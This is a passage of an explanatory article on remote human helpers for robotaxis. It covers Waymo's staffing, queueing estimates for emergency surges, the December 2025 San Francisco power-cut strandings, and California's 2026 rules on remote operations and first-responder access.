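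Finally, the company has to limit the harm from helpers' mistakes. Markey's office reports that every company claimed its driving software would ignore dangerous advice. It also cites an NTSB investigation that found a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a helper and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

Software can reject advice that contradicts the car's sensor data, such as an instruction to drive into a wall. But cars often request help because their own evidence is inconclusive. Koopman gives the example of a car that cannot identify the colour of a traffic light. If the helper wrongly answers "green", the software has no good grounds to reject the answer. If 1,000 cars each send one question an hour around the clock and helpers get 1 answer in 1,000 wrong, the fleet receives 24 wrong answers a day. Most may do no harm, but training and monitoring have to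 keep the dangerous ones rare.

### What staffing figures reveal

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026, about 70 remote helpers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. About half of the helpers work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

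Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Even if they were never idle, that would be less than 1.8 minutes of help per ride. The real figure could be far lower, but nobody outside the company can calculate it, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their helpers intervene. May Mobility objected that the numbers could be misleading because the rate changes quickly and companies have no common way of measuring it, though a shared definition would solve the second problem.

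### When every car asks at once

Average staffing figures are a poor guide to emergencies. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes a helper two minutes. On average,

1,000 × 2/60 = 33

helpers are busy. If the requests are independent, 50 helpers are enough more than 99% of the time.

Now suppose a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes. The company then needs

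1,000 × 2/5 = 400

helpers. With only 50, a queue forms and grows until the waiting cars themselves limit demand, since a car stuck at one junction cannot reach the next. The 50 helpers answer 25 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about every 40 minutes. It spends 3 of those minutes driving, 2 with a helper and 35 waiting. At any moment, about 875 of the 1,000 cars are standing in the queue.

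The cause of the surge also affects the whole fleet in the same way. In Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman points out that cars with the same software react alike, unlike human drivers. Even if 98% of 1,000 robotaxis handle a dark junction correctly, the other 20 may each block a street during an emergency.

A company could keep hundreds of extra helpers on call, but they would have little to do on ordinary days. It could also reduce the number of questions. If the software had information about the power cut and could resolve nine out of ten cases itself, the company would need 40 helpers instead of 400. It could also apply one answer to every car at the same junction, but a wrong answer would then misdirect all of them.

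The order in which helpers answer requests also matters. Smith noticed in images from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a helper who frees a car at the back of a jam may achieve nothing. He suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause longer delays than a shortage of helpers alone would.

Adding staff does not help if the connection fails. Koopman and Widen describe an earlier mass stranding that was attributed to a concert overloading the mobile phone network. The concert was not on the street where the cars stopped.

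### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power in San Francisco, creating a real test of this problem. Waymo (2026) described the power cut in a filing to the Public Utilities Commission, and the city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send a request for a helper to confirm that they may proceed. According to the company, this caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed, which left some cars waiting at dark junctions. One of Waymo's managers said at a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco that the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. but let passengers finish trips already in progress.

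Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times, for a total of at least 53 hours. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. Waymo points out that some stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion, and that some of the retrieved cars were parked out of the way.

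The city's transport agency, SFMTA, identified 42 reported incidents involving automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

Three incidents affected the fire department. Firefighters on their way to the substation fire had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another car blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building in the early evening. At 5:32 p.m., the city had messaged companies to avoid the area, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

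Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, lasting 2 hours and 36 minutes in total. One person was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFMTA cautions that its staff kept these records to run emergency services, so the records probably miss many incidents. It also cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Sources disagree about the cause. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the cars lost their mobile connection, while Waymo blames the volume of requests. Both could have contributed, but the slowdown began at about 5 p.m., hours after the first lights failed, which fits Waymo's explanation better.

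Waymo had set up its confirmation requests early in its deployment and found that they worked in smaller outages, but had not adapted them to the size of its fleet. The hotline's weakness was already on record from an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times without an effective response and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. At the March 2026 hearing, it also reported more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems. It declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would increase its capacity to respond.

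These changes are meant for power cuts, but the next mass stranding had another cause. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked streets for hours (Trock, 2026: *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A helper cannot guide a car out of a lane if its battery is empty. A more general measure would send cars to park while they still have enough charge, whatever is holding up the traffic.

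### California's rules of 2026

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, between the two strandings. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to manual controls. Remote staff must meet new licensing and training standards, and companies must report when their cars become immobilised.

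Local emergency officials can also declare a temporary exclusion zone. Companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message, and no other automated cars may enter. The DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit for violations.

The rules address the December failures quite directly, since the required answer time of 30 seconds is about a hundredth of the length of the longest hotline call. But answering a call does not by itself move a car, and a car that has run out of charge or is trapped behind others cannot leave when ordered to. The DMV's announcement also does not include a minimum number of helpers or a requirement for extra staff in an emergency. Some provisions take effect later than others, so the July stranding does not show whether the rules work.

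San Francisco's mayor called for statewide robotaxi standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports a proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to have companies test them in exercises with the city. Koopman recommends a full-scale rehearsal, like the one US airports must hold every three years. A rehearsal could reveal mistakes that are hard to see in a written plan, such as a wrong phone number or a hotline with too few staff.

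### A permanent need or a shrinking one

Koopman expects robotaxis to need human help for a long time, except in highly constrained conditions, because situations missing from the training data keep arising. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, argues in the Cyprus Mail that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure there is a backup for catastrophic failures.

Billy Riggs, the University of San Francisco professor quoted earlier on traffic breaks, takes the opposite view. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection in December, and that less human intervention would make them safer. Waymo's remedy partly supports him, since the company now wants its cars to cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. However, Waymo made that change after people had studied the failure, and the change does not cover the next unfamiliar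 situation.

Both sides could be right, because help per mile may keep shrinking while the need for help in a surprise stays the same. Suppose better software reduces ordinary requests from one per car every hour to one every ten hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars then keeps only about 3 helpers busy on a normal day, but still needs 400 in a surprise that makes every car request help every five minutes. The surge is 120 times the normal demand instead of 12 times, so the company has less reason to employ enough people for it, and those it employs get less practice.

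The more reliable approach is to design the car to be safe even while nobody answers. People would then be needed mainly to get the service running again, where a delay matters less. Aurora says that if a helper does not respond, its truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco waited at the junction instead. Aurora's statement describes a design requirement, and evidence that its trucks meet it would have to include how often requests go unanswered and where the trucks stop when that happens.
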